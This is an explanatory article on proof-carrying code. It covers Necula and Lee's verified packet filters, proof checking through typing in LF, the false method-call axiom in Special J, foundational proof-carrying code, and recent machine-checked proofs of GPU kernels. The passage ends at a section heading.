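# Proof-Carrying Code for GPU Kernels and Machine-Learning Programs

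## Background: untrusted code, safety proofs and GPU programs

Proof-carrying code is a method for running programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a published set of rules, and a small checker on the receiving computer verifies the proof before the program runs. George Necula and Peter Lee introduced the method in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), which applied it to small network programs inside an operating-system kernel. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups produced machine-checked proofs about GPU kernels, the functions that graphics processors (GPUs) run to train and serve machine-learning models. AI agents now write many of these kernels and many of the proofs.

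Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and code, runs a public hub of ready-built GPU kernels. A single Python function call downloads and loads a kernel. According to Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026), the kernel runs as native code with the same privileges as the Python process that loads it, so a malicious one can do real harm. Hugging Face's *Security* guide estimates that a builder's code may reach thousands or even millions of machines. The loader's main defence is a list of trusted publishers, whose kernels it accepts by default. Hugging Face has also added cryptographic signatures, but in July 2026 the loader did not yet verify them when it loaded a kernel.

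Lists and signatures establish who supplied the code but not what it does, so an honest publisher can still ship a kernel that overwrites other data by mistake. Isolation puts the program in a compartment, such as a separate process, which limits the damage but adds overhead each time data crosses the boundary. Run-time checks guard memory accesses with extra instructions, which slow every run. A safe language such as Java checks types before the program runs and array indices while it runs, but programmers who use it give up the hand-tuned machine code that performance engineers want. Proof-carrying code is checked once, before the first run, and then runs at full speed. The machine code can come from any compiler or person. In Necula and Lee's experiments, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

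### The vocabulary of a program proof

The party that supplies the program is the *code producer*, and the party that checks the proof and runs the program is the *code consumer*. Suppose the producer offers a program that adds up the n cells of an array a:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    s = s + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The consumer has published a *safety policy*, a formal statement of what a program may do. In this example, the policy could allow the program to read cells a[0] to a[n−1] and no other memory. A *precondition* is what is assumed to be true when the program starts, here that n is at least 0 and the array has n cells. A *postcondition* is what must be true when the program ends, here that s equals a[0] + … + a[n−1]. The safety policy includes no postcondition about s, because a program can return a wrong sum without reading memory outside the array.

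The loop is the hard part because n isn't known in advance, so a proof can't go through the rounds one at a time. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true each time a round begins. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s is the sum of the first i cells. It holds at the start because i is 0 and the sum of no cells is 0. A round runs only when i < n, and it adds a[i] to s and 1 to i, so the invariant still holds afterwards. When the loop stops, i < n is false. Since i ≤ n, i must equal n, so s is the sum of the first n cells, which is the postcondition.

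The same invariant settles safety. From the program and the policy, a tool computes a *verification condition*, a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. For the read of a[i], it is:

(0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n) ⟹ 0 ≤ i < n

Finding this proof required coming up with the invariant, but checking it requires no such insight. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which applies a fixed rule such as "from F and G, conclude F", and a *proof checker* only has to confirm that each step fits its rule. Someone searching for a proof must choose among rules and invariants at every point, and no algorithm succeeds for all programs. The method therefore leaves the search to the producer. Necula and Lee already identified generating proofs as its main practical difficulty, so it matters to the subject that AI systems can now write proofs.

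The *certificate* is whatever the producer ships with the program to make checking possible. It need not be a complete proof. Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code* describes a range from the type declarations in Java bytecode to fully detailed proofs. For the summing program, the invariant might be enough, since a simple tool can work out the remaining steps.

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold, including the checker, the policy and the mathematical model of the machine. For example, if the policy lists an array as having 100 cells when it has 90, the checker can accept a program with a valid proof that still reads ten cells of someone else's data.

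### One matrix multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

Matrix multiplications account for the majority of GPU cycles when a typical language model runs, according to PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend*. The product of an M × K matrix A and a K × N matrix B is the M × N matrix C with

C[i,j] = A[i,0]·B[0,j] + A[i,1]·B[1,j] + … + A[i,K−1]·B[K−1,j].

In PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, a programmer multiplies two matrices by writing `a @ b`. This is a *tensor program*: it consists of operations on whole arrays, with no threads or memory addresses. By default, PyTorch passes the multiplication to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels, as a trace by the vendor CloudRift shows. Programmers who want more speed can use PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. *State of torch.compile for training (August 2025)* (ezyang, 2025) reports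 that it typically makes programs 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

The compiler collects candidate kernels from several generators, times them on the GPU in use and keeps the fastest. The candidates differ in, for example, the size of the pieces they work on. One generator can offer hundreds of kernels for a single multiplication, of which the compiler times five by default. As a result, two users who type the same `a @ b` may run different kernels, and a proof about one kernel does not apply to another.

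Experts also write kernels directly, and so, increasingly, do AI agents. The simplest kernel for this job gives each cell of C its own thread:

```
i = blockIdx.y * blockDim.y + threadIdx.y
j = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x
if i < M and j < N:
    s = 0
    for k in 0 .. K-1:
        s = s + A[i*K + k] * B[k*N + j]
    C[i*N + j] = s
```

Every thread runs this code, and only the indices in the first two lines differ. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes threads as grouped into *warps* of 32 that execute the same instruction together. Several warps form a *block*, and all the blocks of one launch form the *grid*. With blocks of 16 × 16 threads, each block has 8 warps, and a result of 1,000 × 1,000 cells needs 63 × 63 blocks.

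That makes 1,016,064 threads for a million cells, and the `if` line stops the 16,064 spare ones. Without it, the thread with i = 0 and j = 1,000 would write to position 1,000 of C, which is the first cell of the next row and belongs to another thread. Threads with i = 1,000 or more would write past the end of the array.

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) proves a kernel of this design correct. It uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write definitions and proofs and a small core program checks them. The kernel has 42 instructions, and the proof has 1,923 lines. The kernel's loop invariant resembles the summing program's, with products in place of cells. When round k begins, s is the sum of the first k products.

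This kernel is slow because N different threads each fetch the same element of A from *global memory*, the GPU's main memory. Faster kernels work in tiles. The threads of a block copy a slab of A and a slab of B into *shared memory*, a small, fast on-chip store that the whole block can use, then multiply from there and move on to the next slabs. The threads wait for one another at a *barrier* twice per slab, once after copying, so that no thread reads a cell before its contents arrive, and once after multiplying, so that no thread overwrites a cell that another still needs. Without these barriers the kernel has a *data race*, meaning that two threads access the same memory with no order between them and at least one of them writes.

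Tests can miss such a race. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write Lean proofs about kernels. It gives the example of a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that lacks the barrier after multiplying. The kernel can pass every test, because on a given GPU the warp may happen to finish reading before any of its threads writes. The instruction set's definition doesn't guarantee that order, so the proof of race freedom fails, and the failure identifies two threads that access the same cell of shared memory.

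An ordinary barrier synchronizes only threads within the same block. Blocks may run in any order, in parallel or one after another, so a block generally cannot rely on a result from another block in the same launch.

A compiler first translates the kernel into PTX, NVIDIA's virtual instruction set. A kernel written in Triton, a Python-based kernel language, passes through three intermediate forms before it becomes PTX, according to PyTorch. A second translation turns PTX into SASS, the machine code for one chip architecture, which the chip executes. According to *CuLifter* (2026), PTX has full public documentation and keeps the program's types and control structure, much of which SASS loses.

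The second translation can happen in advance or, as NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* explains, inside the GPU's driver when an application loads the kernel. Koska and colleagues prove theorems about PTX, including its memory model (the rules for which written values a read may return). They assume that NVIDIA's translator and the chip implement PTX correctly.

An ordinary program on the CPU, the *host code*, reserves GPU memory, copies A and B there, chooses the grid and block sizes, and launches the kernel. Whether the kernel's preconditions hold therefore depends on the host code. If the host code passes M = 1,000 for a matrix with 900 rows, the kernel reads beyond the array even though its `if` line is correct.

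### From one kernel to many GPUs

A training step is a series of launches. For a single GPU, Koska and colleagues join the proofs of successive kernels by taking the memory that one kernel leaves behind as the starting memory of the next. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, however, and training them requires GPUs to exchange data. Suppose two GPUs share the multiplication. One holds the left half of A's columns and the top half of B's rows (A₁ and B₁), and the other holds the remaining halves (A₂ and B₂). Then

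AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂,

and each GPU ends up with a matrix of full size that is only part of the answer until the two exchange their results and add them. The operation that sums arrays across all GPUs and gives each of them the total is an *all-reduce*. Training also uses it to combine gradients, the adjustments to the model that each GPU computes from its own share of the data.

Proofs about individual kernels don't rule out a missing or repeated all-reduce. Either fault makes the model train on wrong numbers, even though every kernel meets its own specification. If one GPU skips the all-reduce while the others wait, the whole job can hang.

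### What a proof could establish

The easiest property to formalize is that a kernel stays within its memory and has no data races. The policy is nearly the same for every kernel. Each address a thread reads or writes must lie inside an array that the host passed to the kernel, and a barrier or other synchronization must separate any two conflicting accesses. The policy's author does not have to know what the kernel computes.

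*Functional equivalence* means that a kernel gives the same output as its specification for every allowed input. Each task needs its own specification, but in machine learning one often exists already. For example, the line `a @ b` can specify a matrix multiplication kernel. Exactly matching outputs are hard to achieve because computers round, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, whereas 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A tiled kernel may add its products in a different order from its reference implementation, and their outputs will then often differ in the last digits.

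Koska and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the numbers as exact real numbers, as do Zhang and colleagues. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026), an automatic verifier for kernels whose warps perform different jobs, does the same. The choice is reasonable, but it means the theorem does not cover rounding errors.

A kernel that fills C with zeros can be safe and still compute the wrong function. Zhang and colleagues model memory as unbounded, so a kernel that computes C correctly but also writes outside its arrays could satisfy their theorem. Races are harder to separate from functional correctness, because a kernel with a race may have no single output to compare with the specification. Wu and colleagues therefore check synchronization and races before they check what the kernel computes.

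A third aim would be to prove that a program serves only a permitted purpose, which is much harder to formalize. A government might want to allow drug research on a cluster of GPUs but forbid weapons design. Both jobs could run the same matrix multiplication instructions on arrays of the same shape. The jobs would differ in where the input numbers came from and how people will use the results, and a formula about registers and memory doesn't describe either of these.

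Proposals for AI chips that run only code with a valid proof would need a substitute for "dangerous" that a formula can express, such as a limit on the number of operations or a list of approved programs. A proof could show that a job stays under the limit. Whoever writes the policy has to judge whether the limit separates dangerous jobs from harmless ones, since a proof checker cannot test this.

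## How the original system checks a program before running it

Necula and Lee built their first system for *packet filters*. A packet filter is a small routine that an application gives to the operating-system kernel, which runs it on every packet that arrives from the network to determine whether the application should receive that packet. Running the filter there avoids switching to the application for packets that it would only discard, but it is risky because code inside the operating-system kernel can overwrite any data on the machine.

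The consumer, here the operating-system kernel, first publishes a safety policy. The producer computes a formula called the verification condition from the program's machine code and the policy, proves it, and ships the code and the proof in one file. The consumer then recomputes the condition from the code it received, and runs the code only if the file contains a valid proof of exactly that condition. The consumer has to compute the condition itself because a dishonest producer could otherwise pair a dangerous program with the condition and proof of a harmless one.

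### What the consumer publishes

The policy contains a procedure for computing verification conditions, the proof rules that a producer may use, and a precondition on the registers and memory. Necula and Lee wrote their policy for the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor. They began with an *abstract machine*, a mathematical model of the Alpha with safety checks added. Before each load from an address a, the model tests a condition rd(a), which is true if the program may read the 8-byte word at a. Before each store, it tests wr(a), which is true if the program may also write there. If a test fails, the model gets stuck because no rule describes a next step.

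A program is safe if it never gets stuck on this model, which happens when a safety check fails. The real Alpha processor doesn't perform these checks, but the proof shows that the program would always pass them, so it behaves the same way on the chip.

The precondition determines which addresses pass. For a packet filter, the operating-system kernel puts the packet's address in register r1, its length in bytes in r2, and the address of a 16-byte scratch area in r3. The main clauses are:

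- r2 ≥ 64
- for every i: (0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8) ⟹ rd(r1 ⊕ i)
- for every j: (0 ≤ j < 16 and j is a multiple of 8) ⟹ wr(r3 ⊕ j)

The symbol ⊕ stands for addition that wraps around at 2⁶⁴, as it does on the chip. The number 64 is the minimum length of an Ethernet packet. Another clause states that the packet and the scratch area do not overlap, so a write to the scratch area cannot change what a later read of the packet returns. The policy also forbids backward jumps, which rules out loops, so every filter finishes. It sets no postcondition on the result, so a filter may accept or reject any packet.

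### From machine code to a formula

The generator walks through the program from the last instruction to the first. For each position k, it writes VC(k), the condition that must hold just before instruction k for the rest of the program to run safely. Each kind of instruction has one rule for computing this condition. In the table, m stands for the whole contents of memory, sel(m, a) for the word stored at address a, and upd(m, a, e) for the memory that results from storing e at address a.

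| Instruction k | VC(k) |
|---|---|
| r := e | VC(k+1), with e in place of r |
| r := Mem[a] | rd(a) ∧ (VC(k+1), with sel(m, a) in place of r) |
| Mem[a] := e | wr(a) ∧ (VC(k+1), with upd(m, a, e) in place of m) |
| if e jump to L | (e ⟹ VC(L)) ∧ (not e ⟹ VC(k+1)) |
| return | the postcondition |

The assignment rule works by substitution. Suppose the rest of the program is safe if r4 < 100, and the current instruction is r4 := r1 + 8. Then the rest is safe if r1 ⊕ 8 < 100 holds before the instruction. The rules for loads and stores also use substitution, but they add a condition that the memory access itself is safe. At a branch, each path has to be safe only when the program takes it, so the generator adds the outcome of the branch test as an assumption for that path.

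When the generator reaches the first instruction, the complete verification condition is:

for all values of the registers and memory: precondition ⟹ VC(1)

### A filter that reads one field

The simplest filter in the 1996 experiment accepts every IP packet and rejects the rest. An Ethernet packet stores its type in bytes 12 and 13. The Alpha loads aligned 8-byte words, so the filter has to load bytes 8 to 15 and extract the two it needs. The type code for IP consists of the bytes 08 and 00. The Alpha treats the first byte of a number as the least significant, so it reads this code as 8. In simplified notation, such a filter could look like this:

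```
1  r4 := r1 + 8                  address of packet bytes 8 to 15
2  r4 := Mem[r4]                 load them
3  r4 := (r4 >> 32) & 65535      keep bytes 12 and 13
4  r0 := 0                       result: reject
5  if r4 ≠ 8 jump to 7           8 means IP
6  r0 := 1                       result: accept
7  return
```

Working backwards, the generator produces:

```
VC(7) = true
VC(6) = true
VC(5) = (r4 ≠ 8 ⟹ true) ∧ (r4 = 8 ⟹ true), which simplifies to true
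VC(4) = true
VC(3) = true
VC(2) = rd(r4)
VC(1) = rd(r1 ⊕ 8)
```

The program contains only one instruction that could be dangerous, the load in line 2. Line 1 turns the question about r4 into a question about the packet's address. The producer has to prove that the precondition implies rd(r1 ⊕ 8):

1. The precondition gives r2 ≥ 64.
2. Since 8 < 64, it follows that 8 < r2.
3. The number 8 is at least 0 and is a multiple of 8.
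4. Putting i = 8 into the clause about the packet gives rd(r1 ⊕ 8).

If the offset in line 1 were 64 instead of 8, the condition would become rd(r1 ⊕ 64), and the same argument would require 64 < r2. The precondition guarantees only 64 ≤ r2. A packet of exactly 64 bytes ends at byte 63, so the program would read past its end, and no proof exists. An offset of 12, where the field actually begins, is less than 64 but also fails, because the policy allows only aligned reads and 12 is not a multiple of 8.

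A producer who needs the word at offset 64 can add a comparison before the load: if r2 ≤ 64, reject the packet. The branch rule then turns the condition into

(r2 ≤ 64 ⟹ true) ∧ (r2 > 64 ⟹ rd(r1 ⊕ 64)),

which is provable with i = 64. Necula and Lee's filter for TCP packets has to deal with a similar case. It finds the destination port at an offset that depends on the length of the IP header, which is itself a field in the packet. The formula for the offset can give values up to 76, so a proof cannot rely on the minimum length alone.

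A policy can also depend on data that changes while the system runs. In another of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating-system kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and a user's program may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Register r0 holds the address of the tag, and the precondition contains the clause

sel(m, r0) ≠ 0 ⟹ wr(r0 ⊕ 8).

Their seven-instruction program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. They deliberately wrote it in an awkward order. It loads and increments the data before it tests the tag, reuses r0 for the data, and finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8 again. The substitutions keep track of all this. The condition for the store comes out as

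sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⟹ wr(r0 ⊕ 8),

where ⊖ is subtraction that wraps around. One arithmetic step, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 = r0, reduces it to the clause in the precondition. Reordering instructions and reassigning registers are typical compiler optimizations, and here they barely affect the proof.

### Why the producer has to supply loop invariants

The backward walk works because every path through a packet filter is finite. In a program with a loop, VC at the top of the loop depends on VC at the bottom, which depends on VC at the top again. To give the generator a place to stop, the producer attaches an invariant to the target of each backward jump. The generator then treats the code between invariants as separate programs without loops, each with an invariant as its precondition.

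Suppose a policy permits loops, and a program adds up the words of a packet, as the earlier example did with the cells of an array. The program keeps the current offset in r5, which starts at 0 and increases by 8 in each round as long as r5 < r2. Because loads must be aligned, the invariant must include the condition that r5 is a multiple of 8. The generator produces three obligations: the invariant holds on entry, it makes the load safe whenever r5 < r2, and each round preserves it. The load's safety follows from the precondition's clause about the packet, with i = r5.

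At an invariant, the generator discards all facts about the registers except those in the invariant. The invariant must therefore repeat any part of the precondition that the loop still needs, which here is the clause about readable addresses.

The consumer does not have to trust the invariant. If the producer claims that r5 is 0 in every round, the entry obligation is provable, but the last obligation is not, because it would require 0 + 8 = 0. If the producer supplies an empty invariant, the load cannot be proved safe because nothing is known about r5's alignment. A bad invariant can therefore cause the consumer to reject a safe program, but not to accept an unsafe one.

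### What the guarantee covers

A 1997 paper by Necula, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, states the resulting theorem for programs with loops. If the verification condition is provable and the program starts in a state that satisfies the precondition, then the program reads only memory that the policy declares valid, and if it finishes, its final state satisfies the postcondition. A program with a valid proof may still run forever unless the policy rules that out in some other way, as the ban on backward jumps does.

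Necula's textbook chapter proves a theorem of this kind by induction on the number of steps the program has taken. At every step, the verification condition for the current instruction is true of the current registers and memory. For a load, that condition includes rd(a), so the model does not get stuck. The rest of the condition is, by construction, the condition for the next instruction in the state that the load produces, so the same argument applies to the next step.

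The theorem is about the abstract machine, which omits the Alpha's pipeline, caches, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee left these out because they judged a complete model too complex to trust and most of the detail irrelevant to memory safety. The guarantee holds on the real chip only if the chip executes each instruction as the model describes.

The 1997 paper's main case study replaces the packet policy with a system of types. Necula wrote an Alpha assembly function to extend programs compiled with TIL, a compiler for the type-safe language Standard ML. The function adds up a list whose elements are single integers or pairs of integers. TIL represents an empty list as 0 and any other list as a pointer to two words, one for an element and one for the rest of the list. The policy consists of rules about this layout. For example, a program may read both words if the pointer is not 0. The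 loop invariant is only that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. Checking the proof took much less time than a trusted optimizing compiler would have needed to compile the same function from source.

### Checking a proof by checking types

The consumer needs a program that can check proofs under either policy, preferably the same program for both. Necula and Lee used the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin designed for describing logics.

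In an ordinary programming language, a type classifies values. The value 3, for example, has type integer. In LF, every formula F has a corresponding type, written pf F, whose values are the proofs of F. A proof rule becomes a function from proofs to proofs. The rule "from F and G, conclude F ∧ G" takes a value of type pf F and a value of type pf G and returns a value of type pf (F ∧ G).

The proof for the packet filter shows how this works. Let h be the precondition's clause about the packet, and let q be a proof that 8 is in range and a multiple of 8. Two rules, here called `instantiate` and `apply`, finish the proof:

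```
h                          : pf (for every i: (0 ≤ i < r2 and i is a
                                 multiple of 8) ⟹ rd(r1 ⊕ i))
instantiate h 8            : pf ((0 ≤ 8 < r2 and 8 is a multiple
                                 of 8) ⟹ rd(r1 ⊕ 8))
apply (instantiate h 8) q  : pf (rd(r1 ⊕ 8))
```

The checker works out the type of the last expression from the inside out, as a compiler does for f(g(x)). It then compares that type with the condition the consumer computed. If q proved a different formula, `apply` would receive an argument of the wrong type and the check would fail.

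To prove F ⟹ G, one assumes F and derives G, but one must not use the assumption outside that derivation. LF represents such a proof as a function that takes a proof of F as its parameter and returns a proof of G. A parameter has no meaning outside its function, so the usual rules for variables prevent the assumption from being used elsewhere.

Type checking can replace proof checking only if the types represent the logic faithfully. Necula proves that they do for first-order logic. Each proof corresponds to exactly one LF expression in standard form, and each such expression of type pf F corresponds to a proof of F. So if an expression passes the type checker with type pf F, a proof of F exists.

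The checker reads the proof rules as data, in a list of typed constants, so a new policy needs a new list but not a new checker. Necula used the same checker for the packet filters and the Standard ML function. The 1996 version was about five pages of C code, and Necula and Lee suggested that programmers who did not trust it could easily write their own.

Proofs in the plain encoding are long because they repeat formulas. For example, a proof of F ⟹ (F ∧ F) in Necula's textbook chapter contains six copies of F. Later encodings omit most such copies, and the checker reconstructs them.

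### Why tampering cannot make a program unsafe

If an attacker changes the filter in transit so that line 1 adds 64 instead of 8, the consumer computes the condition from the altered code and gets rd(r1 ⊕ 64). The enclosed proof has type pf (rd(r1 ⊕ 8)), which does not match, so the consumer rejects the file. If the attacker alters the proof instead, the new proof will usually break a rule or prove the wrong formula.

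Some changes still pass the check. The attacker could replace the 8 in line 5 with 1,544, which is how the Alpha reads the type code for ARP, the protocol that computers use to find each other's hardware addresses. The verification condition stays the same because line 5 doesn't access memory. The consumer accepts the program, which is still safe for the operating-system kernel but now delivers ARP packets to an application that asked for IP packets. An attacker could also replace both the code and the proof with a different valid pair.

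In each of these cases the consumer's policy holds, which is all the method guarantees. An application that must receive the right packets needs either a policy with a postcondition about the result or a cryptographic signature on the file. Necula describes signatures as a complement to proof-carrying code, since they can also confirm that a program is the current version.

### The packet-filter measurements

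Necula and Lee wrote four filters in hand-tuned Alpha assembly language. They tested the filters on a DEC Alpha 3000/600 workstation with a 175 MHz processor, using a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy Ethernet network at Carnegie Mellon University.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Checking time (ms) | Memory for checking (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
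| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
| TCP packets to a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

The file holds the code, the proof and a table of the proof rules used. The proof was about three times as large as the code, and the table took up about a third of the file.

They compared these filters with three other ways of running untrusted filters safely. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the ancestor of the eBPF system in today's Linux, interpreted filters written in a restricted language and checked each memory access as it happened. Its filters were about 10 times slower than the proof-carrying ones. *Software fault isolation* inserts instructions into machine code that confine each memory access to a fixed region. The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected this way.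 They were also about twice as fast as filters written in the type-safe part of the Modula-3 language, according to Necula's 1997 paper.

The comparison with software fault isolation is the most informative because Necula and Lee added the run-time checks to their own assembly code, so the 25% difference is the overhead of the checks. This figure may understate the overhead of enforcing the same policy, since they relaxed the rules for this version to let a filter access the whole 2,048-byte segment that contained the packet, even beyond the packet's end.

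The other two comparisons also measure the benefit of hand-written assembly code over an interpreter or a compiler. With Modula-3, some of the difference comes from safety checks. Its type system could not express that a packet has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler could not remove most of the array-bounds checks. In the proof-carrying version, the precondition includes this fact, which was enough to prove that the read in the example above is safe.

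Checking the proof takes time before the first packet arrives, so the method saves time overall only after enough packets. For the TCP filter, the break-even point was 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against software fault isolation. The last figure is high because the method saves only about 0.06 microseconds per packet in that comparison. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so even then the filter made up the checking time in less than half a minute.

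Necula and Lee also tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. It ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the workstation's operating system. The file was 1,610 bytes, and the check took 3.6 milliseconds. They had to write the loop invariant by hand.

### The limits that Necula and Lee admitted

Generating proofs was the method's main difficulty, and Necula and Lee had only partly automated it. Their theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", took 5 to 10 seconds per packet filter when it needed no help. When it couldn't complete a proof, a programmer had to add another fact about arithmetic, such as that r1 > 0 implies r1 ≥ 0. They considered finding loop invariants the most important unsolved problem for general assembly programs.

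If a proof is too hard to find, the producer can insert a run-time check that makes it easy, such as the comparison of r2 with 64, but the check slows the program. Ordinary program verification lacks this option. None of the packet filters needed a check added for this purpose. For larger programs, Necula thought compilers that produce the proof along with the code were more promising.

Proof size was another concern. At a branch, the generator includes the condition for both paths. If the paths meet again, the condition for everything that follows appears twice. With 20 such branches in a row, it could appear 2²⁰ times, or about a million. Necula and Lee had not run into this problem, perhaps because they wrote their programs by hand and people avoid such code. They proposed adding invariants even where there is no loop, because an invariant cuts the program into pieces with separate proofs.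 Necula's textbook chapter reports that a single formula for a program of millions of instructions often takes up hundreds of megabytes. A better generator avoids building one large formula by passing each condition to the checker as soon as it is ready and then discarding it.

Someone also has to write the policy and can easily miss a detail, as the packet precondition shows. If a packet has 65 bytes, the precondition allows a read at offset 64, because 64 is less than 65 and a multiple of 8. But the read returns 8 bytes, and only the first belongs to the packet. The proof is still valid, but whether the other seven bytes are harmless depends on how the operating-system kernel lays out its memory.

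The proof rules carry a similar risk. Necula admitted that he chose the arithmetic rules "a bit haphazardly" and added more as he needed them. A plausible rule such as x ⊕ 1 > x is false for the largest 64-bit number, because adding 1 wraps around to 0. If the consumer accepted this rule, a producer could derive a contradiction from it and use that to prove any program safe. Policies for real languages need many rules (about 150 for Java's type system), and whoever changes them must prove again that they are sound.

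Necula and Lee suggested that producers might one day propose their own policies, which the consumer would accept if they implied some basic notion of safety. The consumer would then need a reliable way to check claims such as "all programs that obey these type rules are also memory-safe". In 1997 Necula knew of no algorithm that could decide whether an LF encoding established such a claim, so the consumer still had to trust whoever wrote the rules.

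## Making the proof checker small enough to trust

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C, but it was only one of the things a consumer had to trust. Their design has four trusted parts:

- The condition generator. If it left out the test wr(a) for one kind of store instruction, a program could write anywhere and still carry a valid proof.
- The policy, with its preconditions and proof rules. When the policy is a type system, this includes every typing rule.
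- The LF type checker.
- The model of the processor. It has no separate text that a consumer could inspect, because the generator's rule for each instruction contains it.

Necula proved on paper that the generator and the rules are sound, but that proof covers the algorithm and not the implementation that the consumer runs.

These parts grew when researchers applied the method to a full programming language. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000), in *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java*, describe a system from the company Cedilla Systems that turns Java bytecode into x86 machine code with a proof of type safety. The compiler, Special J, can be slow and buggy without compromising safety, because the host rejects any code it cannot verify, but the host's condition generator must be free of bugs.

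In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) put the trusted part of Special J at 36,000 lines of code. Java virtual machines of the time had between 50,000 and 200,000 lines. They also cite a finding that early Java-enabled browsers had about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain twelve such bugs. The estimate is crude, but Special J did have at least one serious error.

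### A false rule about method calls

League (2002), in *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, showed that one of Special J's axioms was wrong. When a Java program calls x.toString(), the machine code looks up the method in a table attached to x and then calls it with x itself as the argument, because the method works on x's fields. League's attack changes the argument:

```
table  := x.methods
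method := table.toString
method(y)                  the safe call is method(x)
```

Suppose x has a field that refers to an array of bytes, and its toString method writes the number 42 into that array. An object y, of a different class, has an integer in the same position. If that method runs on y, it treats y's integer as the address of an array. The attacker chooses the integer, and so can turn any number into a pointer.

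Special J's types recorded a Java class for each object and each method. Here x and y were both declared as Object, and the faulty axiom let the call pass. Nobody noticed the error for more than three years. The LF checker worked correctly throughout, because a proof that uses a false axiom can still be valid.

League's own fix was to describe objects in a standard type theory that already had a soundness proof. Each object has its own hidden type, and a method from x's table accepts only an argument of x's hidden type, so the call with y fails to type-check. This replaces a list of Java-specific rules with a smaller set of general rules, which the consumer must still trust.

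### Proving the typing rules instead of assuming them

*A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 2000) removed the typing rules from the policy. In *foundational* proof-carrying code, the consumer assumes only ordinary logic, arithmetic and a description of the machine, and the producer has to derive everything else.

The description treats a machine state as a pair (r, m), where r gives the contents of every register, including the program counter, and m gives the contents of memory. Each instruction is a relation between the state before it and the state after it. For a load into register d from the address in register s plus a constant c, the relation is:

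readable(r(s) + c) ∧ r′ = (r with m(r(s) + c) in register d) ∧ m′ = m

A second definition, *decode*, specifies which number in memory encodes which instruction. Together, the two definitions give the *step relation*, written (r, m) ↦ (r′, m′). This relation holds when the number at the program counter decodes to an instruction that, with the program counter advanced, leads from the first state to the second. If the number is not a legal instruction, or the load's address is not readable, the state has no successor.

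Appel and Felty kept "safe" as a basic notion with its own inference rule. By 2003 the Princeton group had turned it into a definition. A state is safe if the machine can never get stuck from there, where ↦* means any number of steps:

safe-state(r, m) ≡ for all r′, m′: (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′) ⟹ (r′, m′) has a successor

A program is safe if every state in which memory holds the program and the program counter points to its start is a safe state. For a program whose four instructions are the numbers 8420, 2837, 2938 and 2384, the producer has to prove:

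safe(8420; 2837; 2938; 2384)

In the original design, the producer proves "precondition ⟹ VC(1)", which implies safety only if the condition generator is correct. Here the producer proves directly that the program's bytes are safe. The producer may still use a condition generator to find the proof, but an error in the generator can only lead to a proof that the checker rejects.

Appel and Felty illustrate the proof with a program of two instructions on an imaginary machine:

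```
100:  2210      r2 := Mem[r1]
101:  4070      jump to the address in r7
```

Under the policy, every address from 50 upwards is readable, r1 is greater than 50 at the start, and any state whose program counter equals the initial value of r7, the return address, is safe. The producer supplies an invariant with three cases: the program counter is 100, the address in r1 is readable and the address in r7 is safe to jump to; the program counter is 101 and the address in r7 is safe to jump to; or the program counter is at a safe address. The load leads from the first case to the second because it changes only r2 and the program counter, and the jump leads from the second to the third.

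The invariant must also state that addresses 100 and 101 still contain 2210 and 4070. The original condition generator assumed this. In the foundational version, a store could overwrite the program, so the producer must show that no store does. The foundational version also lets a producer prove self-modifying code safe.

For larger programs the producer needs types, and defines them as statements about memory. A value v is a pair in memory m, with components of types τ₁ and τ₂, if:

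readable(v) ∧ readable(v+1) ∧ (m(v) has type τ₁ in m) ∧ (m(v+1) has type τ₂ in m)

Necula had to include the rule "if v is a pair, the program may read v and v+1" in his policy as an assumption, but here it follows from the definition in one step. A producer who wanted to use Special J's rule for method calls would also have to derive it, and would fail because the rule is false. The consumer's policy no longer has to specify a language or a memory layout, so programs from different compilers can all meet it.

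Creating data is much harder to reason about than reading it. After a store changes memory from m to m′, a pair that existed in m may not exist in m′ if the store overwrote one of its two words. Appel and Felty therefore track the set of allocated addresses and prove for each type that its values remain valid when this set grows and when the program writes outside it. This suffices for programs that never change a data structure after creating it. They left updates to existing data for later work and could not handle one class of recursive types.

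### The 2,668 lines

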